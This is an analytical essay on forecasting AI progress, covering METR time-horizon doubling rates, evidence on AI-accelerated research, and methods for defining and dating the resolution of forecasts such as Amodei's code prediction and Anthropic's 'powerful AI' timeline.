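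If all the task times are wrong by the same factor, these objections affect the horizon but not the doubling time. For example, if people took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error only in the long tasks is more serious, because only the newest models can do them. If the long tasks take half the stated time, the latest models' horizons halve, and the doubling time rises from 131 days to about 155.

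Fithian (2026) reanalyzes the same 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and finds another problem. For AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started near the low end of that range, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may have occurred because longer tasks there are hardly more difficult.

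The flat stretch can't explain all of the growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, with a time horizon of one hour, and 346 days later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 97 days. With the lower figure for Opus 4.6, it is one about every 122 days. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but growth evidently didn't slow when the tasks became harder.

### Three and five years at four doubling times

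The formula for growth over a period is

factor = 2^(days / doubling time)

At 131 days per doubling, the horizon would double 8.4 times in three years (1,096 days), growing by a factor of about 330. The table starts from the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 and converts the results using the 167 working hours per month that METR (2026) counts, or about 2,000 a year.

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 years | Horizon in February 2029 | Growth in 5 years | Horizon in February 2031 |
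|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 48 times | 3.5 working months | 640 times | 3.8 working years |
| 131 days | 330 times | 2 working years | 16,000 times | 94 working years |
| 4 months | 510 times | 3 working years | 33,000 times | about 200 working years |
| 89 days | 5,100 times | 30 working years | 1.5 million times | about 9,000 working years |

The choice of doubling time usually matters more than the choice between three and five years. Moving from the top row to the bottom one multiplies the three-year result by more than 100. Waiting two more years multiplies the result by 13 in the first row, 48 in the second and 64 in the third. The extra two years matter more only when the doubling time is 89 days. Five years of doubling at the slowest rate and three years of four-month doubling give similar horizons, about 4 and 3 working years respectively.

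Rounding the doubling time from 196 days to seven months lowers the projected growth over three years from 48-fold to 35-fold. Statistical uncertainty has a larger effect. The interval around the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days, so growth over three years could be anywhere from 110-fold to 1,200-fold, which would put the horizon between 8 working months and 7 working years.

The starting point matters less. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the 7-hour figure for Opus 4.6 delays every projected date by about three months. The whole interval from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months.

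### Why no row of the table is a forecast

No task in that METR set takes a person more than 30 hours. Since 8 May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even the lowest figure in the table, 3.5 working months, is about 20 times as long as the longest task used to establish the trend.

It isn't clear what the larger figures would mean. METR counts a task as long only if people couldn't split it into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Most human projects that last for months involve colleagues, but METR's tasks don't. METR notes that a three-year horizon might mean replacing a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works alone, and that its tasks can't be used to tell which. There is no human project to compare with a horizon of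 9,000 working years.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most work that nobody checks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and for Opus 4.6 it was a little over one hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio stays the same, the 80% horizon reaches any given length 3.3 doublings after the 50% horizon, which is 14 months later at 131 days per doubling and 21 months later at 196. METR says that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths.

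Time horizons in other fields can be far shorter. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

The doubling time may not stay constant. If it starts at 131 days and each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon grows 83-fold in three years, compared with 330-fold at a constant doubling time. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon grows about 150,000-fold in three years and becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. METR considers an infinite horizon a fair description of AGI, which could by definition do a task of any length that people can. The trend should therefore curve upward at some point if AGI is possible. METR says that in the AI Futures Project's model, the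 rate at which doubling times change can by itself move the date of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to estimate that rate.

### Has progress sped up since 2024?

Epoch AI first reported that the best ECI score had grown by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It warned that its scores for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI also reported that METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

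A change of slope can appear by chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding more strictly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures, then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. For the ECI, the METR horizon and a mathematics index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

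WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which laboratories now train them. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up. But the other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so the evidence for acceleration is strong for that kind of work but weak for other kinds.

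The published ECI scores suggest that AI progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, rather than continuing to accelerate. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

People who expect progress to keep accelerating argue that AI now helps build better AI. Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The central result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training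 compute isn't the cause, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

The case that AI progress is accelerating depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs its successors without people, less than a year away. But thezvi concedes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

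There are other reasons to treat the 1.9 as a high estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of Anthropic's speed came from catching up with the leaders, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

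If the horizon's growth accelerates as much as the index's, a 1.4-fold acceleration would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 131 days to 94, and a 1.9-fold acceleration would shorten it to 69. With a 69-day doubling time, the horizon would grow about 60,000-fold in three years. One company's partly secret data is too little evidence to infer growth this fast, but the possibility is serious enough to keep the faster rows in the table.

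Progress may slow, first because money and electricity are limited. If compute grew 4.3-fold every year, it would grow nearly 1,500-fold in five years. Even if chips became three times as good, laboratories would need about 500 times as much chip time, from more chips and longer training runs. Additional data centers would also need more power, and power stations take years to build. Reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress temporarily. It began as a tiny part of training, so laboratories could multiply the compute they used for it without much effect on their budgets. Once it accounts for a large share of the total, that compute can grow only as fast as the budget does.

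These are good reasons to doubt the five-year column. They are weaker for the next year or so, because METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the work. Better efficiency could also make up for some of the missing compute.

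Naam accepts that benchmark results have improved quickly, but his main argument is that this improvement doesn't describe real work. He calculates that the tasks AI completes with 80% success are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. By his calculation, the horizon people infer from the ECI is 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, and he says the gap is widening.

### Slower measures

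OpenAI's figures support Naam at one success rate but not at another. The November update to its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October 2026, the share of real research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Fitting METR's curve to these percentages gives rough horizons. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges, the March results fit a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes (with slope β = 1.0), and the October results fit one of about 2.2 hours (β = 0.66). The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is between METR's 131 and 196 days. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to about 16, so the agents became hardly more reliable on short tasks, even though they got much better at long tasks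 they used to fail.

The curve rests on only two points, and 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in the calculation, so the 16-minute figure's agreement with Naam's may be luck. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hold the success rate down. Success rates varied greatly by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Still, the 50% horizon on real tasks at OpenAI in October 2026 was several times shorter than METR's figure for a model from February.

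Some of that difference arises because METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code and would finish sooner. More of it probably comes from loosely defined goals. METR's latest study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

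Models improve more slowly when they can't write out their reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this on 43 benchmarks. Without CoT, GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would reach 24 minutes in three years and about an hour and a half in five. Much of the growth in METR's horizon therefore seems to come from letting models write, run code and correct themselves.

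Business use of AI is growing more slowly still. On one US Census Bureau question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Over the same eight months, a time horizon that doubles every 131 days would have grown 3.6-fold. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 40% in July 2029 and 52% in July 2031. An S-shaped curve, which new products often follow as they spread slowly at first and then faster, would give about 46% and 65%. The two methods differ by only about six points after three years, so a forecaster can predict adoption much more precisely than time horizons. But a firm that uses AI for one small job counts the same as a firm that has automated half its work, so the figures may miss much of the change.

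### Which rate suits which forecast

METR's 131 days is the best single rate for forecasting self-contained software tasks with checkable answers. It covers models from before and after the change in 2024, and METR publishes an interval for it. The 89-day rate covers a shorter period that begins inside Fithian's flat stretch, so it works better as a fast case, with 196 days as a slow one. The ECI's 14 points a year is more suitable for forecasting general benchmark performance because it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks.

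When a forecast is about work that somebody relies on without checking, the judge should start from the 80% horizon, or preferably from results on real tasks like OpenAI's. In a field where models are far behind, the judge should add the time needed to catch up. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If the field improves as fast as software has, catching up takes about two years at one doubling every 131 days, or about three to three and a half years at one every 196 days.

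Forecasts about productivity, employment or the economy need a measure of adoption, since a capable model has no effect in a firm that doesn't use it. No published rate of progress is enough to forecast AGI, because nobody knows what time horizon or ECI score AGI would correspond to.

A forecast that something will happen by a given date is well supported if it comes true even at the slow end of the range, and a forecast that it won't happen before a given date is well supported if it holds even at the fast end. Take the claim that AI won't complete month-long software tasks half the time for several years. Task length would have to grow from 12 hours to 167, which is 3.8 doublings. AI would get there in January 2027 if each doubling takes 89 days, in June 2027 if it takes 131, and in February 2028 if it takes 196. Even the last date is much sooner than the 4.6 years that a typical reader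 understands by "several". The speaker would have to argue that the trend is about to break, or that such tasks are unlike METR's. If the claim is about 80% success, the dates for doubling times of 131 and 196 days move to about August 2028 and the end of 2029, and "several years" becomes much easier to defend.

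## Defining the event and fixing the dates of judgement

The forecast date for AI completing month-long software tasks is 14 to 22 months later if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. A judge who chooses the success rate after the deadline can therefore often decide whether the forecast counts as correct. To prevent this, someone has to define the event, and then set the dates for checking it, before anyone knows the outcome.

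### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts, who advise on choices with uncertain results, have a simple check for vague definitions of events. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future but has no judgement. An event is defined clearly enough if she could say whether it happened without asking what anybody meant. Ronald Howard's 1988 paper *Decision Analysis* describes the check as a way to make sure "we know what we are talking about".

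In 2025 Scott Alexander forecast that AI "will be able to replace >50% of humans within 5 years". The forecast has a number and a deadline, but the clairvoyant would still need to know whether "humans" means everybody or only people with jobs, whether an AI has replaced a nurse if it can do her paperwork but can't lift a patient, and whether it has to cost less than her wages. "Able to" is the hardest part to judge, because the clairvoyant knows who will lose their jobs to AI, but not whether AI could have replaced the people who kept theirs.

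To use the test, a judge writes down each question the clairvoyant would ask, adds the answers to the definition and repeats the test on the new definition. Outside mathematics there are always more questions, so the judge stops when the remaining ones are unlikely to change the verdict.

Forecasters can misjudge even a clear question by answering a different one. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls a forecasting tournament that asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views took this to mean "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways. Similarly, someone who believes that AI doesn't really understand mathematics may underestimate the probability that it will reach a certain score on a mathematics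 test.

A precise definition can also pick out an event other than the one people care about. Suppose AGI means AI that can replace people in 99% of the jobs they now do remotely. The forecast then depends on the hardest few jobs, some of which may stay with people because the law requires a responsible human. Most people who ask about AGI want to know when AI will change their lives, which could happen long before or after AI reaches the 99% threshold. A judge can choose two or three precise events instead of one, but the verdicts may then differ.

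### What the criteria must settle

Resolution criteria are the written answers to the clairvoyant's questions, and a forecast about AI usually needs at least seven. The examples in the table come from *2025 in AI predictions*.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Julian Schrittwieser: by mid-2026, models can work alone for "full days (8 working hours)". Is that eight hours of human work, or eight hours of running time? |
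| Threshold | Gary Marcus: home robots in 2026 will be "all demo and very little product". How many sales would be too many? |
| Test conditions | An anonymous forecaster: 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. With or without web search? |
| Cost | Tamay Besiroglu: AI can write number theory papers fit for a top journal for at most $100,000 each. |
| Public or internal system | *AI 2027*: the leading company will "internally develop" a superhuman coder. |
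| Judge | Michael Druggan: the mathematician Daniel Litt will decide whether AI has done interesting research. |
| Source of evidence | A panel of the Forecasting Research Institute: AI's share of US electricity use will rise from 1% to 7% by 2030. Whose statistics count? |

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came on the same day from different test software, so the test conditions should include the software too.

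The gap between an internal system and a public one can be years if the product is a physical machine. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives three dates for a robot that can find its way around almost any American home: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Somebody who asks only when such a robot will "exist" could be given any of the three dates. In a discussion at Tetlock's class, Brooks recommended NASA's scale of readiness levels, which runs from a laboratory demonstration to use on a space mission. A forecaster could name a level on a scale like this.

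The criteria should also say what happens if nobody runs the test. Jessica Taylor, who compiles *2025 in AI predictions*, once forecast that AI would probably not complete the video game *Ocarina of Time* by 2033. Her rules allowed fewer than 100 hours of play on games in the series, and no guides, serious exploitation of bugs or hints that people had designed for this game. The researcher she was debating replied that AI might well manage it sooner if a company made a serious effort, but that no company had much reason to. If nobody tries, her forecast will come true but won't be evidence of what AI can do. A forecast that no AI will have completed the game therefore needs different criteria from a forecast that no AI will be able to, and a judge who wants to settle the second has to arrange the attempt.

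### Ninety percent of which code?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first forecast had to come true by September 2025. The second was only that something "may" happen, so nothing that happened by March 2026 could prove it wrong.

People gave opposite verdicts on the forecast, mostly because they counted different code. About seven months after the forecast, Amodei said it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies that work with it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that it wasn't true even of Anthropic. The Information put the question to Claude,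 Anthropic's chatbot, and got back an F and an estimate that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into production. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, announced that AI had written 100% of his code for over two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

Only Amodei and Greenblatt contradict each other directly, and outsiders can't settle their dispute because Anthropic's code is private. Claude's percentages are a chatbot's summary of industry surveys, so they are rough. Cherny is one engineer, and he runs the product he was praising.

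The forecast was still wrong on its most natural reading. Amodei was apparently talking about programmers' jobs when he made it, so "the code" should mean the code used by businesses in general. Even if Claude's estimate was too low by half, AI was writing well under 90% of that code in September 2025. Amodei's later defence narrowed "the code" to the code of selected companies and described the situation a month after the deadline.

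Even from a correct count of AI-written code, we could infer little about programmers' jobs. Amodei said that teams at these companies were about ten times as productive. But according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic employees estimated a speed-up of only 20% to 40% in results published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although AI was probably writing most of the code they kept. AI makes code so easy to produce that people generate a great deal of it for minor uses, and a count gives those lines the same weight as any others.

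Mark Zuckerberg made a similar forecast in 2025 that is much easier to judge. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI work, and added, "I don't mean autocomplete." His forecast covers only Meta's AI code, sets the threshold at half and excludes autocomplete. Amodei's forecast could have read: "In September 2025, AI will write at least 90% of the lines that programmers add to the finished products of these ten companies, according to figures the companies give an auditor." The clairvoyant would still need a rule for counting lines that AI wrote and a person corrected.

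### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

Anthropic has forecast something close to AGI, which it calls *powerful AI*. Amodei described it in an essay as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and able to do whatever a person can do through a computer and work alone on tasks that take weeks. A company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic has given different timings in different statements.

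| Statement | Wording | Latest fair date |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post on its advice to the US government, March 2025 | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| The advice itself | it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | none |
| The same advice, elsewhere | it "will be built during this Administration" | 20 January 2029 |
| Amodei's essay | it could come "as early as 2026" but might take much longer | none |

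In late 2025 Greenblatt took the blog post, the boldest of these, and turned it into something people could check. He read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year, but allowed Anthropic until the end of June. He took "we expect" to mean a probability of about 50%. Then he replaced the comparison with Nobel winners, which no clairvoyant could apply, with three kinds of work that powerful AI should be able to do almost entirely without people:

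- AI research and development, at least as fast as people do it now.
- The remote part of scientific research at any one company, in most fields.
- The great majority of office jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving in time.

His rule defines a clear failure but not a clear success. If by July 2027 AI has automated AI research but not most office jobs, Anthropic and its critics could both claim to have been right. He also notes that Anthropic didn't promise to release the system, so its employees might learn the outcome months before the public does, although he expects strong public evidence to follow fairly soon.

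If a forecast this important is right, July 2027 is late to find out. Anthropic gave few earlier milestones, so Greenblatt worked out his own. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, so that powerful AI arrives in March 2027. The tasks in his timeline are engineering tasks inside an AI company, and their lengths are the time a skilled engineer new to the task would need.

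| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | much more | all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | much more | all or nearly all AI research and development |

Judged by task length, the September milestone has not come close to being met. The success rates OpenAI reported on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026. Three months of work is about 500 hours, nearly eight doublings more. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from OpenAI, not Anthropic, and research tasks are vaguer than engineering ones. But even if Anthropic's horizon were ten times as long, it would be four and a half doublings short.

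The milestone may already have passed if it is judged by speed-up. Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, more than double the factor of 5 in Greenblatt's table. METR considered those estimates very weak evidence, and Greenblatt had warned that people would find it hard to agree on the speed-up. In Greenblatt's timeline, by about October or November 2026, AI can also usually rebuild a very large program, such as the Rust compiler, and match the original's performance. The operating system that Anthropic reported in November 2026 is a step in that direction, but it is a prototype and a single success.

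Greenblatt's own expectations need checking too. He expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly where that timeline put it in March 2026, usually completing tasks of nearly a day. He doubted Anthropic's forecast partly because METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026, but the measured horizon had reached about 16 hours by May. Progress on METR's kind of task has therefore been faster than he expected, though far slower than powerful AI in March 2027 seemed to require.

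The forecast in the blog post will probably fail, because there is no public sign that AI can carry on AI research without people. But it has seven months left, so it is too early to mark it wrong. The verdict in July 2027 will apply only to the blog post, because "During this Administration" is a separate forecast that comes due in January 2029.

### Ways of setting the date

Taylor uses the simplest method. When she sees a forecast about AI, she sets an email reminder for the last date it allows. Once a year she publishes her verdicts with a new list. The method takes very little effort and can be used to judge forecasts by people who never agreed to be tested, including most company heads.

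But one person chooses the forecasts, the dates and the verdicts, and some of the dates are close to guesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, once asked when the last person who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work was born: "2016? 2020?" Taylor filed this under December 2034, because somebody born in 2016 turns 18 that year and somebody born in 2020 turns 14. Another judge might have waited for the younger child to reach 22, in 2042. A reader also complained that one of her lists consisted mostly of forecasts of fast progress, so she added two sceptics. One of them, the economist Robin Hanson, expected AI to take "centuries" to surpass people at almost everything, which is too long for a reminder to be much use.

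On 1 January 2018, Brooks published tables of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that he has never changed the forecasts or their dates, only the comments beside them. Each forecast has one of three labels: NET ("no earlier than" a year), BY (by a year) or NIML ("not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050). The labels show whether each date is the earliest or the latest he predicted, and readers can compare every verdict with the original wording.

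Fixed wording didn't stop the meanings from changing. In 2018 a self-driving taxi meant a car that needed no human help once it knew where to go. Brooks writes in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that the taxis companies now call driverless get advice from remote staff, by some reports every mile or two. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many of Waymo's cars requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights that they blocked junctions. In January 2025 Brooks introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something looks like the event he said would take longer but isn't what people originally meant. He is probably right about the original meaning. But he added the category seven years into the exercise and it protects his own forecasts, so an independent judge should decide when it applies.

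In the summer of 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) dropped the long tables and judged seven forecasts before their dates. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Brooks bends his rules both against this forecast and in its favour. He now counts taxis with remote helpers, which makes the forecast easier to break, but he also declares it correct 18 months early, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025, planned to serve ten in 2026 and would have to grow fivefold in 2027. The argument is good, and his case on electric cars is stronger still, since he said they wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027 and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. But a fixed date is useful because it ends arguments, and judging early starts a new one, so these verdicts should stay provisional until their dates arrive.

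Brooks's five new forecasts, for the decade to January 2036, are vaguer than his old ones. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands". Without a named task, such as buttoning a shirt in under a minute, the clairvoyant couldn't tell whether that forecast had come true.

Two people who bet on a disagreement have to settle the terms in advance. Marcus, a prominent sceptic, and Miles Brundage, who expects fast progress, have a bet that runs to the end of 2027 and depends on a fixed list of tasks. Druggan will pay an acquaintance called Ludwig $1,000 if, on 31 December 2030, Litt says that AI has not yet generated any interesting mathematical research, and Ludwig will pay Druggan $1,000 if Litt says it has. The word "interesting" would normally fail the clairvoyance test, but this bet passes because the clairvoyant only needs to know what Litt will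 say. Naming a judge works well whenever the event involves taste, provided that the terms also cover who decides if the judge is unavailable.

Bets reveal less about people's beliefs than they seem to. Besiroglu bet Litt that within five years AI would be able to write the number theory papers in the table, "at 3:1 odds in my favor". If that means he wins three dollars for every dollar he risks, he makes money on average if the chance of success is above 25%, since 3 × 0.25 equals 1 × 0.75. He may have thought success unlikely and still been right to bet. Bets are also rare, and a person who expects AI to kill everyone has no reason to bet on it, since they couldn't collect if they won.

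On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, somebody writes a question with criteria and a closing date, and anyone can give a probability and revise it later. The person who settles the question is usually not the person who made the forecast, which avoids Brooks's problem. Researchers use similar records to test AI systems as forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024) stores the date when each set of forecasts was due, the source of the data for each question and the value it resolved to. Most of the evidence about such forecasts covers short periods, which limits its use for judging "several years". The best forecasters in Tetlock's tournament did about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary participants did 80 days ahead, but that doesn't show how well they would do five years ahead. A platform also records what its users think, so it can't show whether Hassabis or LeCun was right unless somebody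 turns their words into a question.

Researchers can ask the same question in yearly surveys to show how opinion changes, but the surveys don't set a date of judgement by themselves. A survey that gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042 can't be proved wrong in 2042, and next year's survey will probably give a different date. Questions about quantities are more useful because researchers can compare the forecasts with measured figures. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the share of working hours that involve help from AI to rise from 2% to 18% by 2030.

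For a remark in an interview, Taylor's method is usually the only one available, because the speaker won't bet and has no scorecard. A judge can improve it by publishing the criteria along with the date and asking someone who disagrees to check both. Forecasters who want others to trust their record should keep tables like those Brooks published in 2018 and have somebody else judge the forecasts.

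### Different dates for "by" and "not before"

A "by" forecast should be judged on the last date it allows, but a "not before" forecast should not. Elon Musk made a "by" forecast in 2025 when he said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". That forecast can fail only when 2026 ends.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027. If AGI arrived before 2028, this "not before" forecast would fail that day. It needs a definition of AGI as much as Musk's forecast does. If a company's announcement were enough to establish that AGI had arrived, Marcus's forecast would already have failed in September 2026, when OpenAI welcomed people to the "AGI era".

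In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) colours a forecast red if the event came before its "no earlier than" date, meaning he was too pessimistic, and blue if the event missed its "by" date. He considered a paler blue for events that had still not happened years after their "no earlier than" date. Those forecasts were correct, but they misled anyone who took the date as a hint of when to expect the event. To avoid this, Brooks sometimes gave both dates. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning no earlier than 2023 and by 2027, so his forecast could be wrong if the event came too early or too late.

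When the time is vague, the judge should give the speaker the benefit of the doubt. That means judging a "by" forecast at the end of the longest period the words can fairly mean, and a "not before" forecast at the end of the shortest, since the speaker has promised only that much time without the event.

### A convention for "several years"

The dates below are a convention, and nobody has shown that they match what speakers mean. A judge should use them only if the speaker never gave a number. For "several years", the judge should check the forecast 3, 5 and 10 years after the day the speaker made it.

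The dates come from the range of readings estimated earlier for "several". Three years is the dictionary minimum, five is the median reading rounded up, and about 91% of readings are ten years or less. By the same method, the dates for "a few years" would be roughly two, three and six years. For "soon", a judge has to get a number from the speaker or leave the forecast ungraded.

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the head of a laboratory predicts that AI will be able to run a company's accounts alone in "several years", and that the criteria for this are already clear. The checks fall on 1 December in 2029, 2031 and 2036.

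| The AI arrives | "Within several years" | "At least several years away" |
|---|---|---|
| before December 2029 | right | wrong |
| December 2029 to December 2031 | right | right, but sooner than many readers expected |
| December 2031 to December 2036 | right, but later than most readers expected | right |
| after December 2036, or never | wrong | right |

If the speaker says only that the AI is "several years away", with no "within" or "at least", it is fair to read the forecast as meaning both. The forecast fails if the AI arrives before December 2029 or hasn't arrived by December 2036.

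In the two middle rows, both forecasts are right. If the AI arrived in 2033, someone who had said "within several years" and someone who had said "at least several years" could both claim victory, because the wording of their forecasts doesn't conflict. The judge should therefore publish the result at all three dates. By reporting "Not yet after five years, still open until 2036", the judge can tell readers that most of them would have expected the AI by now, without declaring the speaker wrong.

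A speaker who finds it unfair to wait only five years, or too lenient to wait ten, can avoid both by naming a year.

### Objections

Hindsight is a problem for forecasts made before anybody wrote criteria for them. A judge who sets the rules in 2026 for a forecast from 2021 already knows what AI can do, and may choose the definition that produces the expected answer. A fixed convention takes the choice of dates away from the judge. For the event, the judge can write a strict definition and a lenient one and report both verdicts. Amodei's code forecast fails under both "all code" and "code in production", so the judge doesn't need to choose between them. The judge can also look for an opposite forecast in the same words and check that the rules treat both alike.

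It may be unfair to hold people to dates they never gave, especially in a remark on a conference stage, because they may have meant something quite different. The speaker's own explanation should therefore always replace the convention, if it dates from before the outcome was clear. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that humanoid robots wouldn't take jobs "anytime soon (and by that I mean not for decades)". The words in brackets extend the forecast to at least January 2045, far later than any judge would have assumed without them. Speakers who haven't explained themselves can be given a chance to object, as Greenblatt did when he published his interpretation of Anthropic's forecast well over a year before its deadline and invited corrections. If the speaker says nothing, the judge can still record the verdict as applying to a stated reading of the words.

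The most serious objection is that the dates come too late. A verdict in 2036 on a remark from 2026 is useless to a government that has to decide on AI policy in 2027. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) face the same difficulty with forecasts of human extinction, where feedback is slow and good substitutes for the real outcome are hard to find. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. This gives a result within weeks and may show who understands the arguments. But forecasters can agree and all be wrong, so these scores can't replace the check in 2036.

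Milestones are a better answer when somebody can work them out. Greenblatt also wrote down how he would revise his forecast. If AI in June 2026 matched the fast timeline, with engineers about three times as fast and AI usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15% and put even odds on its arrival by the start of 2031. If 2026 went roughly as he expected, he would move to slightly later dates. Readers can hold him to that within months. Anthropic could have done the same, which would have made its forecast far more useful to the government it was advising.

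## Scoring a forecast, and how earlier dated forecasts came out

Forecasts that state a probability are usually judged by their *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Unlike a verdict of right or wrong, the score distinguishes a forecaster who gave an event a 55% chance from one who gave it 99%.

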